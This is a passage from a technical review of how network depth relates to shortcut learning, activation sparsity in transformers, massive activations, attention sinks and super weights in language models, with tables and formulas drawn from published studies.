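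$$\text{local: } x_{i_1}x_{i_2}\cdots x_{i_k}, \qquad \text{global: } \sum_{j=1}^{d} x_{j+i_1}x_{j+i_2}\cdots x_{j+i_k}.$$

The list wraps around, so the last input neighbours the first. A 2-local label might depend on whether the first two inputs have the same sign. The corresponding 2-global label depends on the products of all neighbouring pairs, so every input contributes.

For $k = 2$ and $k = 3$, networks with seven hidden layers made fewer errors on new examples than networks with one hidden layer when the label was local. They made more errors when the label was global. For $k = 1$, the shallower network did better on both kinds of label. Mori and Ueda tuned the learning rate separately for each network and trained each one until it classified every training example correctly. Their comparison avoids two weaknesses of Hermann and colleagues' grid, which used one learning rate and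 a fixed number of steps.

Extra parameters don't explain the benefit of depth for local labels. A seven-layer network with about 100,000 parameters beat a one-layer network with about a million on the 2-local label. In a follow-up, *Interplay between depth of neural networks and locality of target functions*, Mori and Ueda (2022) kept the number of parameters fixed by making deeper networks narrower. They found the same opposite trends when the networks predicted the sum or product itself, when the training labels contained added noise, and when other functions replaced the products.

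The follow-up also tested the neural tangent kernel, the theory of extremely wide networks from the previous section. The kernel predicted that errors on the 2-local function would increase with depth, but in trained networks they decreased. Real networks matched the kernel only at small learning rates, and the best learning rate was often larger. The kernel therefore misses at least some effects of depth that arise when a network's features change during training.

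These results partly fit the idea that deeper networks favour low rank. The average gradient outer product has rank 2 for the product of two inputs and rank 98 for the sum of all neighbouring products in a list of 100 inputs. It has rank 1 for both the 1-local and 1-global functions, and depth affected these two functions in the same way. But deeper networks did worse on both, so a preference for low rank can't be the whole explanation.

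Each of these tasks has only one useful signal, so the errors don't measure how much a network relies on a shortcut rather than a core feature. They do make it less likely that depth favours shortcuts as a general rule. If the core feature were a product of two inputs and the shortcut were spread over the whole list, extra layers might help the network learn the core feature.

Mori and Ueda suggest that deep networks are good at local labels because small differences in the input grow from layer to layer. To test this, they trained networks on random labels, which contain no rule to learn, and checked whether changing any single input by a fixed amount changed the network's decision. Decisions changed more often with seven hidden layers than with one, which they interpret as a tendency to learn local features. However, a network equally sensitive to all 100 inputs would also change its decisions,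 so the result shows that the deeper networks were more sensitive, but not necessarily that they relied more on a few inputs. Comparing the most influential input's share of the total influence at each depth would distinguish the two.

ResNets trained on photographs show a loosely similar pattern. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, 2021), wide networks were slightly better at recognising scenes in ImageNet and deep ones at recognising consumer goods, even when their average accuracy was the same. Recognising a scene may depend more on the whole picture than recognising a product does, but the study didn't test this explanation.

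Nguyen also reports that when a network is very deep or wide for the amount of training data, many consecutive layers have nearly identical activations. These layers preserve the directions in which activations vary most. Removing some of them didn't affect accuracy, so added layers may do little to change what the network relies on.

### Simple features and important features

Studies of a single network can show where simple and complex features appear, although they cannot show what happens when the number of layers changes. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, examined a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They split the activations just before its final layer into 10,000 learned directions and treated each as a feature. They defined the complexity of a feature $z$ as

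$$K(z) = 1 - \frac1n\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} I_\ell(z),$$

where $I_\ell$ measures how well a linear decoder can predict the feature from layer $\ell$. For a feature with a variance of 1, $I_\ell$ is the share of that variance the decoder explains. If the decoder explains 90% at each of four layers, the complexity is 0.1. If it explains nothing until the last layer and everything there, the complexity is 0.75.

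Importance was the average absolute value of gradient times input, $\mathbb E\,|z\,\partial y/\partial z|$, where $y$ is the score for a class. Gradient times input is exact here because the final layer is linear.

The simple features included sky, sea, lines and watermarks, and the complex ones included whiskers and insect legs. After the first pass through the training data, importance had no clear relation to complexity. After 90 passes, simple features tended to be more important. Complex features mattered little individually, but accuracy fell noticeably as Fel and colleagues removed more of them. A ranking of the top features would therefore understate how much the network relied on the rest.

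The features' average complexity rose early in training and then levelled off, but the complexity of the most important 1% fell. Fel and colleagues compare this to sedimentation, with important features becoming available at earlier layers. But they extracted a new set of features after each pass, so simple features could have replaced complex ones in the top 1% without any feature moving to an earlier layer. Fel and colleagues add that some features may score as important simply because they are more common.

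Their results also complicate the theory behind *DeNetDM*, in which high-rank attributes disappear as layers are added. In the ResNet-50, residual connections carried simple features forward almost unchanged, while complex features developed gradually and became easy to decode only near the end of the network. Complexity and rank are different measures, but if a core feature takes many layers to compute, a shallow network may be unable to use it.

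### Which layers contribute to a shortcut

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much each part of a network contributes to the errors a shortcut causes. They divided four image classifiers, pretrained on ImageNet, into six blocks each. They trained some blocks on clean data, where the shortcut doesn't predict the label, and others on skewed data, where it nearly always does. To do this, they trained two networks in parallel that shared some blocks, so the blocks could adapt to one another as in ordinary training.

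On CIFAR-10, the shortcut was a clearly visible handwritten digit in the corner of each photograph. Training ResNet-18 on skewed data raised its error on clean test images from 4.3% to 25.3%. Tsoy and Konstantinov divided this 21-percentage-point increase among the blocks in two ways. "Encoding" is the share of the extra error that disappears when the early blocks train on clean data and the later ones on skewed data. "Forgetting" is the share that remains when the early blocks train on skewed data and the later ones on clean data. The table shows how much each share increases with each block added to the early group.

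| ResNet-18 | Block 0 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, digit in corner | 2.4% | 10.5% | 26.1% | 45.6% | 15.7% | 0.1% |
| Encoding, gender in CelebA | 0.7% | −3.2% | 9.2% | 23.0% | 64.5% | 6.2% |
| Forgetting, digit in corner | 0.2% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 19.3% | 76.1% |
| Forgetting, gender in CelebA | −0.2% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.3% | 15.9% | 80.2% |

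The networks encoded the shortcuts mostly before the final layer, but where they did so depended on the shortcut. They encoded the digit in the corner in earlier layers than gender, probably because the digit is easier to detect. No single block accounted for all the encoding or forgetting in any of the four networks.

The final layer accounted for most of the forgetting. When the earlier layers were trained on skewed data, training only the final layer on clean data removed about three-quarters of the extra error in the corner-digit test. "Forgetting" is therefore a slightly misleading name, since the core features were still largely available but the final layer did not use them. This is a problem for the decoding experiments in *DeNetDM*, because a decoder might easily recover the core feature from a network that relies almost entirely on the shortcut.

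The error rates in Tsoy and Konstantinov's study, which was not designed to compare depths, do not support the idea that deeper networks always rely more on shortcuts. When the skewed data contained the fewest exceptions, the shallower VGG-11 lost more accuracy than ResNet-18 on all three datasets. With the digit in the corner, VGG-11's error rose by 45 points, compared with 21 for ResNet-18. VGG-11 has no residual connections and was less accurate to begin with, so its larger loss may have nothing to do with its depth.

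## Larger transformers with fewer active units

Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues compared deep and shallow networks by the image properties they use. Another way to compare them is to count the hidden units that respond to each input. A trained transformer activates only a few per cent of its units at a time, and Li, You and colleagues (2023) found in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* that this share is smaller in transformers with more layers or wider hidden layers.

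### Counting active units

Li and colleagues studied the MLPs inside each transformer layer. For an input $x$, an MLP with $d$ units outputs

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \sigma\big(\langle k_i, x\rangle\big)\, v_i,$$

where $\sigma$ is the ReLU, $k_i$ holds unit $i$'s incoming weights and $v_i$ its outgoing weights. A unit is active if $\sigma(\langle k_i, x\rangle)$ is above zero. The measure is the percentage of active units in a layer, averaged over inputs. ReLUs output exact zeros, so it needs no threshold. An inactive unit adds nothing to the sum, which makes the number of active units an upper limit on how many contribute directly to the layer's output. The count ignores size, so a barely active unit counts as much as an enormous activation (the subject of the next section).

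The main models were T5, which processes text, and the vision transformer ViT. ViT normally uses a smoother activation function than ReLU. Replacing that function with ReLU lowered accuracy on a large set of photographs only slightly, from 47.78% to 47.58%.

| Model | Active units |
|---|---|
| T5-Base | About 3% on average, 1.1% to 12.0% in single layers |
| ViT-Base | 6.3% |
| BERT Base and Large (text) | Less than 10% |
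| ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | More than 10% in every layer |

Before training, about half the units are active, because random weights produce positive and negative sums equally often. The low percentages therefore come from training. In both T5 and ViT, the first and last few layers had a larger share of active units than the middle ones.

### Layers and width varied separately

The standard T5 Large model has both more layers and wider MLPs than the Base model, so comparing them does not separate the effects of depth and width. Li and colleagues therefore trained more T5 models, changing only the number of layers or only the width of the MLPs.

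Many of the middle layers in a 32-layer model had less than 1% of their units active, while every layer of the shallower models had more than 1%. Li and colleagues call deeper transformers "arguably sparser", which seems fair, though the difference is clearest in the middle of the deepest model.

A larger transformer can have a smaller share of its units active in each layer and still have more active units in total. For example, a 12-layer model with 3,072 units per layer and 2% of them active would have about 740 active units. A 32-layer model with layers of the same width and 1% active would have about 980.

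Widening the MLPs also lowered the percentage of units that were active but raised the number of active units. A measure based on shares, such as the Gini coefficient, could therefore rise even though more units respond to each input.

The effect of depth did not appear in smaller language models. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, trained models with 6, 10 and 14 layers and found no clear trend in the share of units active for each token, though they did confirm that wider models are sparser. Their deepest model had less than half as many layers as the one in which Li and colleagues saw the clearest difference, and its design differed from T5's, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, the evidence is stronger for width than for depth.

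### Training on noise

To test whether sparse activity comes from structure in the data, such as meaningful labels or the regularities of natural images, Li and colleagues trained ViT on data without that structure.

| Training data | Effect on active units |
|---|---|
| Real images, all labels random | Under 10% in every layer; fewer in the first five layers, more in the rest |
| Random pixels | Under 10% in every layer; fewer in the first four, more in the last few |
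| New random images and labels at every step | Fewer in the first four layers; roughly 10% to 20% in the next four |

All of these are far below the 50% at the start of training. The model in the last row became sparse even with an unlimited supply of new images, so networks don't need more than enough capacity to fit their data to become sparse.

When only 50% or 70% of the labels were random, the share of active units fell. This seems to conflict with the ablation experiments of Morcos and colleagues, who concluded that networks trained on shuffled labels use more of their capacity. Both findings could be true if a network memorises each image with a small set of units but uses different sets for different images.

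Li and colleagues suspect that training itself causes the sparsity, and they prove that it pushes in this direction at the start. Let $p_i$ be the sum that enters unit $i$, and $y$ the correct output. If the unit is active, the slope of the squared error is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p_i} = \sigma(p_i)\,\|v_i\|^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(p_j)\langle v_j, v_i\rangle - \langle v_i, y\rangle.$$

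The outgoing weights are still random at the start of training, so the last two terms average to zero. The remaining term is positive, so gradient descent tends to reduce $p_i$. An active unit with random outgoing weights adds noise to the output, and weakening it lowers the error on average. The proof covers only the beginning of training. It also doesn't involve the number of layers, so it cannot explain why a deeper transformer would be sparser.

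Sparsity alone is weak evidence that a network relies on strong signals. In a simpler experiment, Li and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on an endless stream of random images and labels. With no signal to rely on, the networks could do no better than guess, yet the share of active units ended close to zero.

### Keeping only the top k activations

In a top-$k$ transformer, each MLP keeps its $k$ largest activations for each token or image patch and sets the rest to zero, during training and afterwards. Li and colleagues trained a ViT with $k = 128$ on ImageNet without adjusting any other setting. They tested it with random labels in the training data and with three kinds of noise in the test images. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

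| Test | Ordinary ViT | Top-128 ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.85% | 74.83% |
| Accuracy with 40% random training labels | 59.44% | 62.13% |
| Accuracy with 80% random training labels | 25.35% | 30.80% |
| Accuracy with Gaussian noise | 39.54% | 42.29% |
| Accuracy with impulse noise | 37.37% | 40.07% |
| Accuracy with shot noise | 38.56% | 40.68% |
| Calibration error | 8.42% | 7.48% |

The limit barely reduced accuracy and made the network more robust and better calibrated. However, a limit of 128 active units per layer removes only about a quarter of the average activity, because the ordinary ViT had just 5.67% of its units active on these data, or about 174 of the 3,072 in each layer.

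The network could also adapt to this limit throughout training. The result shows that 128 active units per layer can be enough, much as a few features could be enough for Wong and colleagues' sparse final layer. It doesn't show that an ordinary ViT relies only on its 128 largest activations.

Li and colleagues obtained similar benefits by penalising activations instead of limiting their number. One penalty grew with the size of each activation. The other grew with its square, so it fell more heavily on large activations. With about 4.5% of units active in both cases, accuracy under Gaussian noise was 42.8% with the first penalty and 40.5% with the second. They conclude that robustness depends more on suppressing small activations than on the size of the large ones.

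### Few units per token, many over a dataset

Sparsity is a local property here, since it means that few units are active on each input. Different inputs can use different units, as in the ten-feature example at the start, so global importance may still be spread across many units.

Li and colleagues counted how often each unit fired over about 410,000 tokens. In the first layer of T5-Base, a few units fired on about half the tokens, but 93.5% fired on less than 10% of them. Every unit fired at least once, and 99% fired on more than 1% of tokens. The other layers showed a similar pattern. Li and colleagues did not measure how much the output depended on each unit over the dataset.

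Wild and Anderson measured activity over three spans of text in a six-layer language model with 32,768 units per layer. The table gives the share of units active at least once in each span.

| Layer | One token | 512 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 71.7% | 79.3% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 58.8% | 71.0% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 73.0% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 50.7% | 86.1% |
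| 6 | 3.0% | 58.0% | 95.6% |

The first and last layers had similar numbers of active units for a single token. Over the longer text, however, the last layer used nearly all its units at some point, while the first reused the same small group. Counting active units per token would not show this difference.

The rarest unit that Li and colleagues observed fired about once in 100,000 tokens, so even the longest span, 8,192 tokens, would usually miss it. But the units it misses seem to matter little. After 5% of training, Wild and Anderson permanently switched off every unit that had been inactive in one batch, about 30% of the total, and found no statistical difference in accuracy over the rest of training. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen units made performance collapse.

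In a comparison of transformers with 6, 10 and 14 layers, the deeper models tended to use a larger share of their units over a whole batch, while local sparsity stayed about the same. If depth concentrated activity on a few units globally, one would expect that share to fall. One layer of the 14-layer model was an exception and used very few of its units.

### From activations to contributions

An active unit may have no effect on the answer, so the number of active units can overstate how many a decision depends on. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) compared activations with contributions to the output in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. They calculated contributions with a version of integrated gradients for hidden units, similar to conductance, and used the score of the network's top answer as the output. For each image, they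 summed each channel's contributions over all positions.

They measured sparsity with the Hoyer index. For $n$ channels with contributions $c_j$, its standard form is

$$H = \frac{\sqrt n - \sum_j |c_j| \big/ \sqrt{\sum_j c_j^2}}{\sqrt n - 1}.$$

The index is 0 when all channels contribute equally and 1 when only one contributes. Suppose four channels each have an activation of 2, but the output is sensitive only to the first. The index is then 0 for the activations but 1 for the contributions, which are (2, 0, 0, 0).

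Across 50,000 ImageNet images, contributions in ResNet-50 were sparser than activations at every layer examined, and they became sparser towards the output. This increase in sparsity is hard to interpret because later layers have more channels, which affects the Hoyer index. In early layers, positive and negative contributions within a channel were often similar in size, so adding them up can hide a channel that affects the output in both directions.

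ViT-B is a vision transformer whose 12 layers have equal width, so it avoids the problem of changing channel numbers. Melander and colleagues measured its residual stream, MLP units and attention outputs, and again found contributions more consistently sparse than activations. For the attention outputs, the sparsity index was about 0.1 to 0.2 higher for contributions than for activations, and sometimes exceeded 0.5. In all three places, sparsity fell over the early layers and then rose towards the end, a pattern Melander and colleagues call an "inverted U", though the shape described is a U. The sparsity of the MLP units came close to the maximum of 1 shortly before the final layer, then dropped in that layer.

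Li and colleagues found roughly the reverse in their own ViT, where activity was sparsest in the middle layers. They counted active units separately for each image patch, whereas Melander and colleagues summed each unit's values over all patches, so the results are not directly comparable. Both findings concern a layer's position within a network and don't show what happens when a network gains layers.

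Contributions in ResNet-50 also became more varied across classes as they became sparser for each image. Melander and colleagues averaged the contributions for each class and counted how many independent patterns they needed to describe 95% of the variation. This number rose in layers closer to the output. Later layers therefore seem to rely on a few units for any one image while using a broad range of units across the dataset.

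Melander and colleagues tested whether contributions identify the channels a network needs, using a sparse autoencoder to find groups of channels that contribute together. For the class "black widow", removing the top 2% of channels in the two most relevant groups greatly reduced accuracy on that class and had little effect on other classes. Eliminating a class took more removals when the groups were based on activations. In the later layers of ViT-B, removing the residual-stream channels selected for a class by activation harmed other classes more than the class itself.

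### Language models without ReLU units

Current language models rarely produce exact zeros. Most use gated MLPs, which compute

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_d\big((W_u x)\odot \sigma(W_g x)\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so that each value from $W_g$ acts as a gate on the matching value from $W_u$. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU, whose gate uses a smooth function called SiLU, as the most widely adopted version, with Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral as examples. SiLU turns most negative inputs into small negative numbers, so counting zeros would suggest that nearly every unit is active.

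The alternative is to remove small values and see when performance suffers. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) keep the largest activations that together make up a chosen fraction of the total absolute activation. With activations of 6, 3 and 1 and a fraction of 90%, this keeps the 6 and the 3. They define critical sparsity as the largest share of activations that can be set to zero this way while the model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy.

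This test comes closer to measuring reliance than the T5 counts because it removes units from a trained model without letting it adapt. But it ranks units by activation and ignores their outgoing weights, so a better ranking might allow more removals.

Critical sparsity tended to increase with model size in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, but varied considerably between tasks. Szatkowski and colleagues attribute some departures from the trend to uneven growth in depth and width, especially in Qwen, so the results don't isolate the effect of adding layers.

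*Q-Sparse* (2024) gives a scaling law for models that run with a share $S$ of their activations at zero. Their loss with $N$ parameters is

$$L(N,S) = E + \frac{B + C\exp\!\big(\beta/(1-S)\big)}{N^{\alpha}},$$

where the other letters are constants. The extra loss from any given level of sparsity is proportional to $1/N^\alpha$, so it shrinks as models grow. Depth doesn't appear in the formula.

### The ratio of width to depth

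In *Sparsing Law*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2024) trained ReLU language models with nine different ratios of width to depth, keeping the size fixed at about 100 million parameters. Width here means the size of the residual stream, whereas Li and colleagues varied the number of MLP units.

Their measure takes outgoing weights into account. If $n_i$ is everything that unit $i$ adds to the MLP's output, they skip the units with the smallest $n_i$ and calculate the relative error

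$$\frac{\big\|\sum_{i\in D} n_i\big\|}{\|\mathrm{FFN}(x)\|},$$

where $D$ is the set of skipped units. They allow the same relative error in every layer and raise it until the model's perplexity is 1% higher. The units that remain count as active.

The share of active units rose in proportion to the width-depth ratio (the width of the residual stream divided by the number of layers) until the ratio reached about 114, then stayed near 8%. Below 114, deeper and narrower models were sparser than shallower and wider ones of the same size. But the models performed best at ratios between 74 and 282, and very deep, narrow ones trained poorly, so the trend applies to models that worked well only between 74 and 114.

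This result agrees with Li and colleagues' experiment on depth, in which adding layers also lowered the ratio. However, Luo and colleagues narrowed the residual stream as they added layers, to keep the number of parameters fixed, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

When models with similar ratios of width to depth grew from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, the share of active units hardly changed. It rose by 1.7 percentage points with ReLU and fell by 2.7 with SiLU. In a later ReLU model with 2.4 billion parameters, 6.48% of units were active. Shape may therefore explain some of the sparsity that other studies attribute to size, although Szatkowski and colleagues tested much larger models and used a different measure.

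More training data made ReLU models sparser and SiLU models less sparse, with sparsity approaching a limit in both. Luo and colleagues compared models of different shapes and sizes at these estimated limits. This is safer than comparing them after the same number of training steps, because the larger models took longer to approach their limits.

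## A few enormous activations in language models

Most language models contain a handful of activations that are thousands of times larger than the rest, and setting them to zero ruins the model. These activations hardly change from one text to the next, so they carry very little information about the input. The model's dependence on them is therefore weak evidence that it relies on only a few features of the input.

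### Size, number and place

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, measured the residual stream rather than the units inside an MLP. The stream holds a list of numbers for each token, and each position in the list is called a dimension. They call an activation massive if its absolute value is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. The table gives the largest absolute values at one layer of three models.

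| Model | Largest | Second | Third | Fourth | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 802 | 477 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 781 | 51.0 | 50.5 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 1,015 | 468 | 0.3 |

The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B is about 13,000 times the median. For a short sentence, the model has at most four massive activations among the roughly 40,000 at a layer, and LLaMA2-13B has only two.

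Massive activations always occupy the same few dimensions, such as 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B. The tokens that have them vary between models. In LLaMA2-13B only the first token has them, whatever word it is. In LLaMA2-7B the first full stop or line break also has them, and in Mixtral other punctuation marks and words such as "and" and "of" have them as well.

These enormous activations also appear suddenly. In LLaMA2-7B, they are absent after the first layer, present after the second, and then stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32.

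### Zero and the average give opposite answers

Sun and colleagues set the massive activations either to zero or to their average over 100 texts, only at the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the model run normally.

| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
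| LLaMA2-7B | Set to the average | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to the average | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero had no effect. The vision transformer CLIP ViT-L showed the same pattern. Setting its enormous activations to zero greatly reduced accuracy, but setting them to their average barely changed it.

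The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 across the 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141, or about 6%. Replacing it with its average removes only this variation, and the model evidently works without it. Sun and colleagues therefore describe massive activations as biases, constants that enter the calculation regardless of the input. In Li and Janson's ablation terms, nearly all the damage from setting the activation to zero is spoofing rather than deletion.

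Measured concentration therefore depends heavily on the method. If the other 40,000 activations in LLaMA2-7B averaged 0.3, the four massive ones would make up about 31% of the total. Zero ablation would identify them as indispensable, but an attribution method that used their average as its baseline would give them almost no credit, because their values barely differ from that average.

However, the experiment changed the values of the massive activations but not their positions. In LLaMA2-7B, these activations can occur at the first full stop, whose position depends on the text, and the model could still use that information.

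### How one layer produces them

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations to one or two early MLPs of the gated kind. For the tokens in question, the gate is almost linear, so the output is a product of two linear functions of the input. In each affected dimension $k$, this reduces to roughly

$$\text{output}_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2,$$

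where $h$ is the token's normalised input, $s$ is a particular direction and $\lambda_k$ is a large constant. An input with ten times the component along $s$ produces 100 times the output. All the affected dimensions share nearly the same $s$, so they become massive together and in fixed proportions. If $\lambda_k$ is 10 in one dimension and 6 in another, the outputs always have a ratio of 10 to 6.

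In these models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself. The early attention layers therefore apply the same linear calculation to it in every text, which turns it towards $s$. In the seven models tested, over 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first, but rarely in other positions. Full stops and line breaks behave similarly because early attention heads make them attend mostly to themselves.

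Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the large values stay there once they appear. The middle layers typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller in those dimensions. Near the end of the network, one or more layers cancel the large values by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

Other work also traces massive activations to a small part of the network. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that they emerge in a single "emergence layer" in models of different sizes and families. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that one dimension of the input to an early MLP controls whether they appear.

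### From massive activations to attention sinks

Each block divides a token's list of numbers by its root mean square before using it. Suppose the list has 4,096 numbers, of which two are 2,500 and −1,500 and the rest are 0.5 in size. The root mean square is about 46, almost entirely because of the two large numbers. Division turns the large numbers into about 55 and −33 and shrinks the others to about 0.01. Two tokens with the same massive activations therefore give the next block almost the same input, even if the words are different.

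Setting the two large numbers to zero would lower the root mean square to 0.5. The remaining numbers would then be normalized to 1, about 90 times their previous normalized value. This may explain much of the damage from zero ablation, because the later layers never received such inputs in training.

An attention head scores each available token by comparing the current token's "query" with that token's "key". Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which the head uses to take a weighted sum of the tokens' "values". In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found that most scores for ordinary tokens were negative, while scores for tokens with massive activations were slightly positive. If 100 ordinary tokens score −5 and one token scores 1, softmax gives that one token 80% of the attention. Researchers call a token that draws heavy attention regardless of its meaning an attention sink.

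The head's output for token $k$ then has two parts:

$$\sum_{i \in C} p_i^k v_i \;+\; \sum_{i \notin C} p_i^k v_i,$$

where $p_i^k$ is the attention weight on token $i$, $v_i$ is that token's value and $C$ is the set of sinks. Sun and colleagues found that the first sum was almost identical for every token and similar across texts, so it acts as another constant. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) adds that the first token's keys and values are unusually small, even though its activations in the residual stream are large. A map of attention weights can therefore suggest that a model relies mainly on the first word of a text when that word contributes almost nothing specific.

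Sinks may be useful because a head's attention weights must sum to 1, even when it has nothing to contribute, and a sink is a harmless place for that weight. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks prevent information from different tokens from mixing too much. Sun, Canziani and colleagues think sinks let some heads concentrate on nearby words. Massive activations may have a further role. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, found that the growth of these activations during training closely tracks the model's accuracy on deliberately perturbed inputs, though this is a correlation.

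### Models that work without them

If massive activations supply constants, a model given constants another way shouldn't develop them. Sun and colleagues tested this by training a small GPT-2 model in which every attention head had an extra learned key and value that didn't depend on the text. The model developed no massive activations and performed as well as the standard version. Three other ways of adding constants didn't eliminate massive activations.

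In a larger test, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with seven billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design or training at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
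| Normalisation replaced by a function of each number separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Input-dependent gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Training loss only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The largest activation ranges from 153 to 38,470 among models with almost the same perplexity, so its size is a poor indicator of how well a model works. Sinks can also be common when activations are modest and rare when activations are enormous. The LLaMA2 models thus seem to depend on massive activations because of how they were designed and trained, not because predicting text requires them.

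Some of these changes reduce the enormous activations rather than remove them, since a value of 520 is still large. Gating had a similar effect in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), where it reduced the largest activation in Qwen-1B from 17,536 to 378.

### One weight that can disable a model

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that removing one of the billions of weights in Llama-7B left the model unable to write sensible text. They call this weight a super weight.

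| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Super weight removed, massive activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

The super weight sits in an early layer, where the MLP writes its output to the residual stream. Each number the MLP writes is a sum of unit activations times outgoing weights. When one activation and its weight are both unusually large, their product dominates the sum and creates a massive activation. Removing the super weight cut that activation by 75%. The locations also match in LLaMA2-7B, where the super weight is in the second layer and feeds dimension 2533, one of the two dimensions that Sun and colleagues identified.

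Restoring the massive activation recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must do more than produce that one constant value. The true figure may be lower, because the published scores for two of the seven tasks could contain a copying error. After restoration, those two scores equal the originals to two decimal places, while the other five recover only partly.

Without the weight, the model is more likely to predict very common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. With the weight removed, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Yu and colleagues also multiplied super weights by factors between 0 and 3, and found that modest increases could improve accuracy very slightly. These tests don't show how much of the weight's remaining effect varies with the input and how much is also constant.

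The same doubt applies to the critical units that Qin and colleagues found and set to zero, because some of them may supply constant values to later layers. Holding the units at their average values instead would show how much the models rely on the information they carry about a particular text.

Models differ in how much they depend on a single dimension. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) removed the dimension with the largest activations from each of two models and tested them on a small set of mathematics problems. LLaDA-8B, which has one dominant dimension at every token position, generated repetitive text in loops. Llama-3.1-8B, which has several dimensions of comparable size, lost only a little accuracy.

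Similarly, *BERT Busters* (2021) reports that disabling less than 0.0001% of a model's parameters, all in a few "outlier dimensions", significantly disrupted six earlier models related to BERT. It attributes this to large scaling factors and biases that coincide in the same dimension throughout the model. The follow-up *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) disabled each such dimension by setting 24 parameters to zero, so these results also don't show whether the dimensions supplied information or constants.

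Later work uses "outlier features" to mean dimensions with large activations at many tokens, whereas massive activations occur at very few tokens. Using one such definition, Sun and colleagues counted 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. None of these dimensions contained massive activations.

### More layers, or certain layers?

The clearest pattern concerns layer position. The table converts the block numbers that Sun, Canziani and colleagues report into layers.

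| Model | Layers | Massive activations appear | Later layers cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | Layer 2 | Layer 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | Layer 4 | Layers 39–40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | Layers 4–5 | Layers 27–28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | Layer 5 | Layers 45–48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | Layer 7 | Layers 35–36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | Layer 7 | Layer 40 |

The larger Qwen2.5 model has 20 more layers than the smaller one, but its massive activations start at almost the same layer. Most of the extra layers lie between the layer that creates the activations and those that cancel them. A deeper model therefore has massive activations in more layers, but the extra layers don't make them larger or more numerous.

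The size of massive activations has no consistent relationship with the number of layers across model families. LLaMA2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B both have 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, but Mixtral's largest activation is nearly three times as large. LLaMA2-13B has 40 layers, but its massive activations are smaller than those of either model. LLaMA2-70B is deeper still and has activations above 15,000.

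The number of super weights also has no clear relationship with model size. It rises from one to three between Llama 7B and Llama 30B, but Llama 2 has one at both 7B and 13B. Most super weights are in early layers, although one of the four in OLMo-7B is in a much later one.

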